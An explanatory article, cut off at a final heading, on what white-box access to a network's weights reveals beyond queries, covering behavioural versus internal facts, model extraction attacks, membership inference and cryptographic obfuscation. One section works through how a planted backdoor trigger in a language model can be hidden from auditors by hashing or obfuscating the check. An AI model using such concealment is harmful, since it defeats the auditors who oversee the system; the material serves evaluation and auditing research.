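# Informational and Computational Advantages of White-Box Access to Neural Networks

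## Facts about a network and the two ways weights can help

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which its developers set by training it on examples. An inspector with black-box access can give the finished network inputs and record its outputs. Each input together with its output is called a query. An inspector with white-box access has the constants and the plan of the computation, and can examine or change any part of it. This inspector can also run the network to make any query, so white-box access is always at least as useful as black-box access. How much more useful it is depends on what the inspector wants to know and how much computing power they have.

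The comparison matters in practice because outside evaluators of the most capable AI systems can often only query them, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Cryptographers have long studied a theoretical version of the comparison, asking what someone can learn from reading a program but not from using it.

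### Weights, activations and gradients

A network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a constant called a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum (a common choice replaces negative sums with zero). Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how many units each has, and which units feed which.

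An activation is the number that a unit produces while the network processes one input, so activations change from input to input. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each of many numbers in the computation, and each slope is how quickly a chosen output would rise if that number rose slightly. Developers train networks using gradients with respect to the weights. An inspector who has the weights can instead compute the gradient with respect to the input, and learn from a single calculation which small changes to the input would make a behaviour of interest more likely. Without the weights, the inspector would have to change the components of the input slightly, one at a time, and query the network again after each change.

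Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A separate step then picks the token. It may always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

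### Levels of access

The labels "black-box" and "white-box" come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses them for AI systems. Grey-box access lies between the two extremes and combines queries with some limited view of the system's internals. The table shows roughly what each level allows.

| What the inspector can do | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
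|---|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs and read outputs | yes | yes | yes |
| Read output probabilities | no | often | yes |
| Read activations | no | sometimes, in part | yes |
| Compute gradients | no | no | yes |
| Train the network further | no | usage varies | yes |
| Copy the weights | no | no | yes |

Usage differs most over fine-tuning, or further training. Casper and colleagues place it beyond ordinary grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box, but count choosing the loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, as white-box. They also count as black-box several aids that go well beyond a public chat window, such as a view of the model's written reasoning or a version of the model without its safety training. In forensics, "grey-box" has a different meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*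 (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and other deployment records, but nothing from inside the model. The label "grey-box access" therefore doesn't establish what an evaluator could see, and a reader still needs to check.

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the inspector may run any process on the network through the developer's machines but may not copy the weights. This is nearly equivalent to full access for learning about the network, because the inspector can still perform every calculation. The ban on copying protects the developer against theft.

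### Behavioural facts and internal facts

Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, so it is useful to distinguish behavioural facts, which depend only on a network's input-output function, from internal facts, which can differ between networks that share that function.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock face with 59 hours, so that 58 + 3 gives 2. Whether such a network gives the right sum for every pair of numbers is a behavioural fact. An inspector can check it by trying all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs.

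*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an internal fact. The researchers studied small networks that take a pixel's position and return its colour, so running a network on every position draws a picture. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images over many generations by picking the ones they liked. The researchers took a second network with the same layered architecture, started it from random weights, and trained it by standard methods to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, and each shows its network's output on every input.

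The two networks have little in common internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and both halves of the face use the same computation. The trained network shows no symmetry until the final layer. Varying a single weight in the bred network can raise or lower the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas doing so in the trained network distorts the image. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was just as orderly when examined through combinations of units rather than unit by unit. They re-expressed the activations in a different set of axes and moved the weights in random directions, and the disorder remained.

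No list of pixels, then, can show whether the two halves of the skull share a computation, yet the answer bears on how the network will respond to editing or further training. Training copies a picture only approximately, but the same work also contains an exact case. The bred network began as an irregular web of connections, and the researchers converted it into regular layers without altering the computation. Both forms produce the same picture, so which form a given network has is a strictly internal fact.

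### The input-output table

In principle, weights add nothing to what unlimited queries can reveal about behavioural facts, provided that the network is deterministic (the same input always produces the same output) and the set of possible inputs is finite. An inspector can try every input and record every output in a table, which is the network's input-output function. By definition, a behavioural fact cannot differ between two networks with the same table, so the completed table settles every such fact.

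Access to the weights gives an *informational advantage* when it lets someone establish a fact that no number of queries could establish, as is the case for internal facts. It gives a *computational advantage* when queries could also establish the fact, but using the weights takes fewer queries, less computing time or both. For a deterministic network with finitely many inputs, any advantage in establishing behavioural facts is computational.

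The argument applies to language models because they accept texts only up to a maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>4699</sup> possible inputs. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators must therefore rely on rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try, and that they tend to miss failures outside the usual test sets. Since nobody can test every input, a computational advantage can determine whether anyone ever learns a given fact about the network.

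### Random outputs and hidden probabilities

The table argument needs to be modified when the model samples its outputs, because each query then returns one random draw and the behavioural fact of interest is a probability. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer to some input one time in a million. An inspector needs about three million draws on that input to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the answer even once. More draws make the estimate more precise, but no finite number of them can prove that a probability is exactly zero. An inspector with the weights can compute the probability directly. Under a grey-box arrangement, an inspector can also get it from the log-probabilities that some interfaces return, which is why Charnock and colleagues recommend using them instead of repeated sampling.

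If an interface returns only the most likely token, queries cannot reveal some facts about the network. For example, Zhong and colleagues compared two network designs that learn the same sums in clock arithmetic. In one design, the logit for the correct answer depends strongly on the difference between the two numbers being added, while in the other it depends only weakly. On an index from 0 (full dependence) to 1 (none), the two networks scored 0.17 and 0.85. Both return the same sums, so an inspector can tell them apart by ordinary queries only if the interface also returns the logits. Whether a fact counts as behavioural therefore depends on what one counts as the output.

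Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two designs had learned different algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the algorithm is the same. They downloaded trained networks published by Zhong's team and grouped the units that respond at the same frequency. In both designs, the activations of these groups form nearly the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Both teams had every weight, yet they disagreed about the algorithm. The weights determine the internal facts, but having them does not guarantee a correct description of those facts.

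Even greedy decoding, which is deterministic in theory, can produce different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large open model produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times with sampling switched off. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the engineers made the additions independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. Someone who runs the weights can make this correction, but someone who queries a busy server has to treat the outputs as slightly random.

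### A secret trigger of four tokens

Suppose, for example, that someone has planted a backdoor in a language model, a behaviour that appears only on inputs with a secret pattern called the trigger. The trigger is a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The model misbehaves when the prompt is exactly that sequence, and otherwise it responds as a clean model would.

There are 50,000<sup>4</sup> = 6.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> candidates. At a million queries a second, trying them all takes about 198,000 years. No choice of queries avoids this in the worst case, by an argument in *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988). An adversary who has not fixed the secret string can answer "no" to every guess while more than one candidate remains. Each answer rules out at most one candidate, so the search must go through all but one of them. If the builder chose the trigger at random, the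 search takes half as long on average, or about 99,000 years.

The figure depends on a partly correct trigger having no effect on the output probabilities. If each correct token slightly raised the probability of the hidden behaviour, an inspector who could read probabilities would find the tokens one position at a time, in at most 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 queries, or a fifth of a second. The figure also falls if the trigger works anywhere in a text, since one long prompt can then test thousands of candidates at once.

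The benefit of reading the weights depends on how the builder stored the trigger. We can compare three versions of the model that have identical input-output tables and so differ only in internal facts.

**The legible trigger** The blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* (2014) gives the equivalent in ordinary software, a routine that compares what the user types with a password written in the code, where anyone who opens the file can read it. If the weights store the trigger as readably, the reader learns, without querying the network, that a check exists, which four tokens satisfy it and what happens when they do. A trained network seldom stores anything as plainly as a line of code, so "legible" here means that some known method can extract the tokens with modest effort.

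**The hashed trigger.** Here the builder uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute on every input but hard to reverse. Given the output for a randomly chosen input, any efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist (a proof would also show that P ≠ NP), but cryptographic hash functions are widely used candidates. The network stores only the hash of the trigger and compares it with the hash of each incoming prompt, as a computer does when it checks a login password.

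The reader of these weights can see that there is a check. The reader can often delete the comparison, or force it to succeed and watch the hidden behaviour unless the builder has encrypted that behaviour with the trigger as the key. But the reader cannot read the trigger from the weights. *On obfuscating point functions* (Wee, 2005) studies this construction and describes its intended guarantee, that someone who sees the stored value can do little better than hash one guess after another (a dictionary attack).

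A dictionary attack is a real threat to a trigger this short, because hashing a guess takes far less computation than running a language model and no server limits the rate. A machine that computed a trillion hashes a second would get through all 6.25 × 10<sup>18</sup> candidates in about 72 days. If the trigger had ten tokens instead of four, the same machine would need more than 10<sup>27</sup> years. The protection also depends on a mathematical assumption that may be false. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Their joint statement said that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. If someone found such a flaw in the hash function, they could recover the trigger from the same weights.

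**The scrambled check.** The hashed version still contains a hash computation followed by a comparison, and an inspector who finds this in a language model will want to know why it is there. In the last version, the builder scrambles the whole check so that an efficient reader cannot recognise it. Cryptographers call this obfuscation, and Marianer and Rothblum (2009), in the lecture notes *Program Obfuscation*, treat the password check as perhaps the simplest function one would want to obfuscate. If the scrambling is perfect, an efficient inspector learns nothing more about the backdoor from the weights than from queries. The inspector cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor, and cannot find a comparison to delete or force. How close real constructions come to this ideal depends on the kind of program.

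An inspector with unlimited computing time would find the trigger in all three versions by running the network on every candidate. The weights always contain enough information to identify the trigger, so the builder can only increase the computation needed to find it.

### Advantages relative to a budget

So far the advantage of weights over queries in this example is computational, because enough queries would find the trigger. It can become informational if the inspector has a query budget, a limit on the number of queries. With a budget of one billion, the chance that at least one query hits a randomly chosen trigger is about 1.6 in ten billion. The inspector will almost always get a billion answers that a clean model would also have given, and no further computation on those answers can distinguish the two models. The inspector could still distinguish them using legible weights, so the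 advantage of weights is informational relative to a budget of one billion queries. It is only computational relative to a budget of 6.25 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which is enough to find the trigger.

Theorists usually let the budget grow as a polynomial in the size of the program, while an evaluator's budget may be a number of dollars or days. Either way, a saving in queries becomes an informational advantage when the budget is too small to cover the queries needed without the weights.

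The hashed trigger shows that computing time needs its own limit. Classical information theory ignores computing time, so it treats hashed weights as identifying the trigger just as well as legible ones (provided no other candidate has the same hash). But a reader with an ordinary computer can find the trigger much more easily from legible weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) measures information as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. On this approach, computation alone can create information. An inspector who spends 72 days hashing guesses has gained information in this sense, even though the weights determined the result from the start.

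A claim that white-box access reveals what black-box access cannot should therefore state how many queries the black-box inspector may make and how much computing each inspector may use. If the black-box inspector may make a billion queries and each inspector may use an ordinary computer for an hour, the claim is true of the legible trigger. For the hashed trigger, the claim is false about which four tokens it contains, but true about whether the model contains a check.

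## What queries can recover and what they leave open

The four-token trigger is hard to find because every wrong guess produces the same output as a clean model. Most of a network's weights are easier to detect because they affect the output over wide ranges of inputs. An inspector can often infer these weights from the outputs, which researchers call model extraction. How much the inspector can recover depends on the network's depth and on what the interface returns. Some facts remain unknown however many queries the inspector makes.

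### A network with one unit

A network with one input x and one unit might compute f(x) = max(0, 2x − 6). The unit multiplies x by its weight, 2, and adds its bias, −6. It then replaces any negative result with zero, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit).

Suppose an inspector knows that a network has one ReLU unit but does not know its parameters. Queries at x = 4 and x = 5 return 2 and 4. Both outputs are positive, so the unit is active at both points, and the graph between them is a straight line with slope 2. That line reaches zero at x = 3, which is the kink where the unit switches on, so the two queries determine the output for every x.

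Queries do not uniquely determine a network's weights, because different weights can compute the same function. The network 2·max(0, x − 3) has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −3 and an outgoing weight of 2. The network max(0, 2x − 6) has an incoming weight of 2, a bias of −6 and an outgoing weight of 1, and it returns the same output for every x. In general, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. So does swapping two units in a layer, together with their weights. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, call these symmetries scaling and permutation, and every ReLU network of this type has them. The scale of a unit's weights therefore cannot be recovered from queries and has to be read from the weights themselves.

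Queries reveal even less about units that never switch on or off within the permitted inputs. Suppose the interface accepts only values of x from 0 to 10, and the network has a second unit, max(0, x − 100). This unit outputs zero on every permitted input, so queries cannot reveal its weights or even its existence. A unit that is always active affects the output, but it contributes a straight line with no kink, which adds to the lines from other such units. On the permitted inputs, max(0, x + 5) + max(0, x + 7) and 2·max(0, x + 6) both equal 2x + 12, so queries cannot distinguish the two units from the single one.

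### From kinks to whole networks

With more than one input variable, the kink becomes a boundary. For example, the unit max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12) switches on or off at the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 12. An inspector can locate that line by looking for sudden changes in the slope of the output, and the line determines the weights and bias up to a common factor.

Rolnick and Körding extended this idea to deeper networks. Boundaries from the first layer are flat, while those from later layers bend wherever they cross an earlier boundary, because the earlier unit starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units, so an inspector can recover the network layer by layer. They proved that the boundaries determine the architecture and the hidden layers' weights, up to scaling and permutation, provided that the boundaries of every pair of connected units cross.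 The proof also requires a technical condition on the regions between boundaries and excludes some networks that randomly drawn weights almost never produce. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

Locating a unit's boundary does not reveal on which side the unit is active. Because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), a unit active on one side and a unit active on the other produce the same kink. Their outputs differ only by a linear term, which other units could supply. Trying every combination of sides for a layer of 256 units would take 2<sup>256</sup> attempts.

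This problem held the field back for years. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) recount in *Navigating the Deep* that in 2020 Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) from about three million queries. But their method for choosing the sides took time exponential in the number of units. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, reduced this to polynomial time and applied their method to a network with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters. They assumed, however, that the inspector already had each unit's weights apart from the sign, and Liu and colleagues note that the existing method for finding those weights failed beyond the third layer.

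Liu and colleagues then ran the whole attack in polynomial time on networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. They assumed that the inspector knows the architecture, may submit any real numbers as input, and sees the raw output in 64-bit precision. For a network trained on images of handwritten digits, the attack took under two hours and about 300 million queries. That network has about 6,800 parameters, so the attack used more than 40,000 queries per parameter, compared with about 30 for the shallower network of 2020. It recovered 99.7 per cent of the weights that can affect the output, but the missing weights affect the output on about a quarter of the input space. On a network with 16 units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

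Some of the weights are missing because of a gap in the method rather than a limit on queries. The method measures the weight from unit A to unit B at points where B switches between inactive and active while A is active. If A is inactive wherever B switches, the method misses the weight, even if both units are active elsewhere and the weight affects the output there.

Units that are almost always active cause a related problem. Ito, Miura and Todo found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) that the number of queries needed to observe some units switching grows exponentially with depth, so attacks that rely on seeing every unit switch do not always run in polynomial time. They instead infer such a unit's contribution from the kinks of the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the unit stays active.

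In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same team, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), extracted networks from class labels alone, such as "3" or "7" for a digit. They recovered every unit except those active on at most 1 per cent of random inputs. For networks with six hidden layers of 16 units, this took about 106 billion queries, which would take more than three years at a thousand queries a second. Across four networks, the copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5 to 100 per cent of 100,000 inputs. Those inputs were random noise, so the figures do not directly measure agreement on real images. Labels also reveal less about a network than raw outputs do, since doubling every logit changes no label.

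Some reported extractions rely on more than queries. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) labels its experiments "assisted" because several stages read gradients, activations and true weights. It also reports output agreement separately from weight recovery, since a copy can imitate a network's outputs without having the same weights.

### The last layer of a commercial language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) lists several reasons why these attacks do not carry over to commercial language models. The models take tokens as input, so an inspector cannot change an input by a tiny amount. They are also far larger, contain parts other than ReLU layers, and return outputs of limited precision. The paper's attack therefore starts from the model's final layer.

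A language model's last layer turns a short list of activations, the hidden vector, into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. If the hidden vector had only two numbers and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, every list of 50,000 logits would be a weighted sum of the same two lists. An inspector who collects logits for many prompts can therefore find the length of the hidden vector by counting how many lists are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The same data give the layer's weights up to an unknown linear transformation, because the inspector cannot tell from the outputs which axes the network uses for its hidden vector.

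With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues applied this method to five of its models. They found that hidden vectors have 1,024 numbers in ada and 2,048 in babbage, and recovered ada's last layer for $4 and babbage's for $12. They also found the hidden vector lengths for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed these lengths but asked them not to publish them. They estimated that recovering the last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other.

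The attack depended on OpenAI's interface, which returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. The attack can work without the log-probabilities, but then needs about 3.7 queries per logit instead of 0.25. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method past the last layer.

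A test on the open model GPT-2 Small gave a hidden vector length of 757, although the actual length is 768. The team traced the difference to the network, which effectively uses only 757 dimensions. Like the inactive unit, the other 11 exist in the architecture but have no measurable effect on the outputs.

### Extraction of transformer blocks in 2026

Work in 2026 removed some of the obstacles that Carlini and colleagues listed. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions in a text. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gave the first guarantees for recovering the parameters of standard attention from queries. According to *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026), the number of queries needed for one attention head (a single copy of the mechanism) grows in proportion to d², where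 d is how many numbers represent each token.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, Zheng, Chen and Dong (December 2026) extracted a complete transformer block, which combines attention with ordinary layers. The largest block they extracted had about 1.05 million parameters. Each query returned 256 numbers, so the attack needed fewer than one query for every two parameters. It also worked when the block computed in a coarse 16-bit format, where the copy's outputs differed from the original's by at most 0.8 per cent.

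A commercial model would still be much harder to recover, because it stacks many blocks and accepts only tokens. Zheng and colleagues used synthetic blocks of known architecture, submitted arbitrary real numbers in place of tokens, and read the block's output directly. Even in this easier setting, queries cannot separate certain matrices that the block uses only as a product, just as you cannot tell whether 12 came from 2 × 6 or 3 × 4.

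| Target | What each query returns | Approximate queries | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, 8 hidden layers of 8 units (Liu and colleagues) | raw output, 64-bit | 300 million | 99.7% of weights that affect the output |
| Digit network, 6 hidden layers of 16 units (Ito and colleagues) | class label | 106 billion | all units except rarely active ones |
| OpenAI's babbage (Carlini and colleagues) | log-probabilities of top tokens | under 40 million | last layer, up to a linear transformation |
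| One synthetic transformer block (Zheng and colleagues) | 256 numbers | under 500,000 | close estimates of all parameters, up to symmetries |

### Circuits that queries cannot tell apart

These attacks recover internal facts partly because the inspector starts with other information, usually the architecture, and can often submit any real numbers. Without those advantages, outputs may fit several different internal mechanisms, or circuits. Consider two networks that take inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and return 1 when the inputs differ:

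- Network A computes max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x).
- Network B computes max(0, x + y) − 2·max(0, x + y − 1).

Network A has one unit for each way the two inputs can differ. Network B counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1. If the interface accepts fractions, one query can tell them apart, because at x = y = 0.5 network A returns 0 and network B returns 1. If the interface accepts only 0 and 1, no query can tell them apart, because the networks agree on all four possible inputs. Language models are closer to the second case, since users can submit only tokens.

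Even with real-valued inputs, queries cannot always distinguish two networks. The networks max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 3) and 2·max(0, x − 3) give the same output for every real x, although the first has two units and the second has one. Rolnick and Körding's theorem excludes such exact duplicates because they are vanishingly rare among networks with random weights, but someone who builds a network by hand can include as many as they like.

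Reading the weights distinguishes A from B immediately, but it does not always identify a single circuit as responsible for a network's answers. A third network could add half of A's output to half of B's and answer "different" when the total exceeds ¼. If an inspector deletes A's half, the remaining total is ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they match, so every answer is still right. Deleting B's half instead has the same result. White-box access reveals both circuits and lets the inspector run this test, but either circuit alone is enough to explain the answers.

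### Past and future training

Outputs also do not show how the weights were produced. Someone could have set the weights of max(0, 2x − 6) by hand, trained the unit on examples at x = 4 and x = 5, or trained it on examples at x = 6 and x = 7. If all three methods gave the same weights, reading the weights would not show which method was used either.

Weights sometimes preserve information about training that outputs lose. For a unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight a, plain gradient descent with very small steps keeps w² + b² − a² constant, because the slopes of the training loss L always satisfy w·∂L/∂w + b·∂L/∂b = a·∂L/∂a. This quantity is 4 + 36 − 1 = 39 for max(0, 2x − 6) and 1 + 9 − 4 = 6 for 2·max(0, x − 3). If this kind of training produced both networks, they must have started from different weights. An inspector can conclude this from the weights but not from queries,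 because the two networks give the same output for every input.

The two networks also respond differently to further training. Both return 2 at x = 4. Suppose a developer trains each on that input with a target of 3, taking one gradient step of size 0.01 on half the squared error. The first then returns about 2.21 and the second about 2.69. The second changes more because its larger outgoing weight amplifies changes to the weight and bias before it. An inspector could not predict this difference from queries made before the training, but could observe it with fine-tuning access.

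### Whether weights reveal more about training data than the loss does

Membership inference is the attempt to determine whether a network's training data included a particular record, such as a patient's file. The answer matters for privacy. The usual evidence is the network's loss on the record, which measures how far its output is from the correct answer and tends to be lower for records used in training. An inspector who has the record and can read output probabilities can compute the loss from a single query.

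Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) argued in *White-box vs Black-box* that the weights add nothing to this evidence. Training involves chance, so the same data can lead to many sets of weights. They assumed that training produces weights θ with probability proportional to exp(−S/T), where S is the sum of the losses on the training examples and the "temperature" T represents how random the training is.

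Under this assumption, adding a record z to the training data multiplies the expression by exp(−ℓ/T), where ℓ is the network's loss on z. When the inspector compares the hypotheses that z was and was not in the data, everything else about θ cancels. If the rest of the training data is known, the logarithm of the odds that z was included is

(τ − ℓ)/T + the logarithm of the prior odds,

where τ is roughly the loss on z that one would expect from a network trained without it. With even prior odds, T = 0.5, τ = 1.2 and ℓ = 0.2, the log odds are 2 and the probability of membership is about 88 per cent. Any other weights with the same loss on z would give the same answer. When the rest of the data is unknown, the inspector averages over the possibilities, and the weights still matter only through ℓ. Estimating τ is difficult, but it does not require the weights of the network under investigation.

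Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed formula for how training distributes the weights. Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The formula suits a variant that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero, but ordinary training takes a finite number of steps, and their size does not shrink to zero. Suri and colleagues derive a different distribution, in which the probability of the weights also depends on the gradient and curvature of the loss.

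Their score for a record therefore includes the loss, how far the record would push the weights, and whether it would push them in the same direction as the rest of the data. Computing the last two requires the weights, so they conclude that the best possible membership inference requires white-box access.

The derivation assumes that the loss is close to quadratic near the point where training settles, that training has reached a steady state, and that removing one record leaves both the curvature and the minimum loss almost unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect the last condition to hold for large datasets and typical records, but not for outliers.

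The "black-box" inspector in this dispute sees only the loss on the record, not the answers to unlimited queries. Extraction could in principle supply much of the missing information. But the push on the weights depends on their scale, which queries leave open. (Many training methods penalise large weights and so favour a particular scale, which an inspector who knew the method might be able to guess.)

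Earlier experiments had given little reason to prefer white-box attacks. Suri and colleagues cite work by Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, whose classifier, trained on activations and gradients, did not do significantly better than a black-box attack based on the loss. Suri and colleagues compared their own attack with LiRA, a leading black-box attack that compares the network's loss with the losses of 127 reference networks. The table gives the probability that each attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training set. Guessing would score 0.5.

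| Task | White-box attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying shopping records | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Classifying images of clothing | 0.594 | 0.578 |
| Telling odd digits from even | 0.542 | 0.568 |

The white-box attack's advantage on shopping records was larger at strict thresholds. When each attack could wrongly flag only one non-member in a thousand, the white-box attack found 7.5 per cent of the members and LiRA found 1.0 per cent. The difference on clothing images was within the reported variation. LiRA did better on the digits, even though Suri and colleagues chose that task because it was likely to satisfy their assumption of a quadratic loss.

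The white-box attack also assumed knowledge of every other training record. To separate this advantage from the effect of the weights, Suri and colleagues gave a black-box attack the same knowledge. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the white-box attack scored 0.791 and the black-box attack 0.737. However, ordinary LiRA scored 0.767 without the extra knowledge, and a version with it scored only 0.633. The black-box attacks evidently used the additional records poorly, so the comparison may overstate what the weights contributed.

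The records that each attack flagged are better evidence that the weights carry different information. When both attacks were set to flag about 30 per cent of non-members, the white-box attack and LiRA each found about 65 per cent of the members. They classified only 44 per cent of the members the same way, whereas two independent attacks with those success rates would agree on about 54 per cent.

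All these networks were very small, with at most a few layers, and calculating the curvature takes too much computing power for most larger ones. Suri and colleagues also say they do not know how much their optimal attack outperforms the best possible black-box attack.

Later papers have studied both white-box and black-box attacks. *ImpMIA* (2025) presents a white-box attack that exploits gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) considers an auditor who sees successive versions of a network during training, and designs one attack that uses changes in the weights and another that uses only the loss. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (2026) studies only black-box attacks, relying on a 2019 optimality result to treat them as nearly as effective as white-box ones. This choice is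 reasonable for studying outside attackers, who seldom have the weights. The result is a weaker reason to limit an auditor to queries, because its proof depends on a model of training that ordinary stochastic gradient descent does not follow.

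## How cryptography and complexity theory compare code with queries

An extraction attack shows that queries can recover certain weights. It is harder to prove that a program's code gives its reader nothing beyond what queries would give, because the claim covers every way of reading code, including ways nobody has invented. Cryptographers approach such proofs by simulation. For any efficient algorithm that reads the code, they try to construct a second algorithm, the simulator, that can only make queries but reaches the same conclusions equally often. If every such reader has a simulator, the code gives efficient readers no advantage over queries.

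Suppose a program adds a fixed number, 7, to its input. The simulator queries the program at 0, receives 7, writes its own copy of the program and runs the reader on the copy. It therefore reaches the same conclusion as the reader would. But if the programmer also left their name in a comment, a reader of the code can report the first letter of the name. No simulator can match this, because the name never affects an output.

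### The virtual black-box definition

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, turned this idea into a definition in 2001. An obfuscator is an efficient, randomised procedure O that rewrites a program C as a new program O(C). The new program must compute the same function, and its size may be at most a fixed polynomial in the size of C. O makes C a virtual black box if for every efficient reader A and every polynomial p there is an efficient simulator S that satisfies the following condition, in the notation of Bitansky and Canetti (2014), in *On Strong Simulation and Composable Point Obfuscation*:

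|Pr(A(O(C)) = 1) − Pr(S<sup>C</sup>(1<sup>|C|</sup>) = 1)| ≤ 1/p(n)

The condition must hold for every program C in the class under study, once n is large enough. The symbols mean:

- C is the original program, and n is the number of bits in its input.
- A(O(C)) is the reader's verdict after studying the scrambled program. It is a single bit, and its probability reflects the random choices of both A and O.
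- S<sup>C</sup> is the simulator with the power to query C. It can submit inputs and receive outputs, but it cannot see the code.
- 1<sup>|C|</sup> is a string of ones as long as the program. It tells the simulator how large C is and lets the simulator's running time grow with that size.
- 1/p(n) is the tolerance. With p(n) = n³ and n = 100, the two probabilities may differ by at most one in a million.

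Although the reader's verdict is only one bit, the condition is equivalent to requiring that no reader guess any yes-or-no fact about C noticeably more often than the simulator does. The simulator S may be chosen after the reader A, so it can contain A's entire code, including any built-in list of guesses.

### Limits on queries and limits on computing

The simulator for a virtual black box has limited computing and limited queries, so if no simulator exists, the definition alone does not show which limit is responsible. Bitansky and Canetti proposed a weaker condition, the virtual grey box, in the first version of their paper in 2010. It keeps only the limit on queries. (The name is unrelated to grey-box access in audits.) The formula stays the same, but the simulator has unlimited computing time and can make at most q(n) queries, where q is a polynomial. If a scrambled program meets this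 condition, a polynomial number of well-chosen queries determines everything that an efficient reader gets from the code. The code therefore gives no informational advantage relative to a polynomial query budget, although it may still save computing.

Bitansky and Canetti proved that when the simulator has unlimited queries as well as unlimited computing power, the formula above is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation, which cryptographers first defined without a simulator. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient reader can tell their scrambled versions apart.

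The proof starts with an unlimited simulator that queries C on every input, searches the class for a program with the same size and function, obfuscates that program and runs the reader on the result. The reader cannot distinguish this result from the obfuscated C, so its verdict is nearly as likely to be 1 in either case. Conversely, two programs with the same function give the simulator identical answers, so its verdict is equally likely to be 1 for both. For each program, the reader's probability of a verdict of 1 is within 1/p(n) of the simulator's, so the reader's two probabilities are within 2/p(n) of each other.

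| Simulator's computing | Simulator's queries | Condition | Advantage that the code may still give an efficient reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| polynomial | polynomial | virtual black box | none beyond polynomial savings |
| unlimited | polynomial | virtual grey box | computational |
| unlimited | unlimited | indistinguishability obfuscation | computational, and informational relative to a polynomial budget |

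A simulator with polynomial computing and unlimited queries would not need a separate entry in the table, since it only has time to make polynomially many queries. Under indistinguishability obfuscation, the weakest condition, an efficient reader still cannot learn any internal fact about the original program except its size, because it reaches the same verdicts for two programs of the same size that differ only in internal facts. Indistinguishability obfuscation does not protect facts about the program's behaviour.

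### Guessing a password

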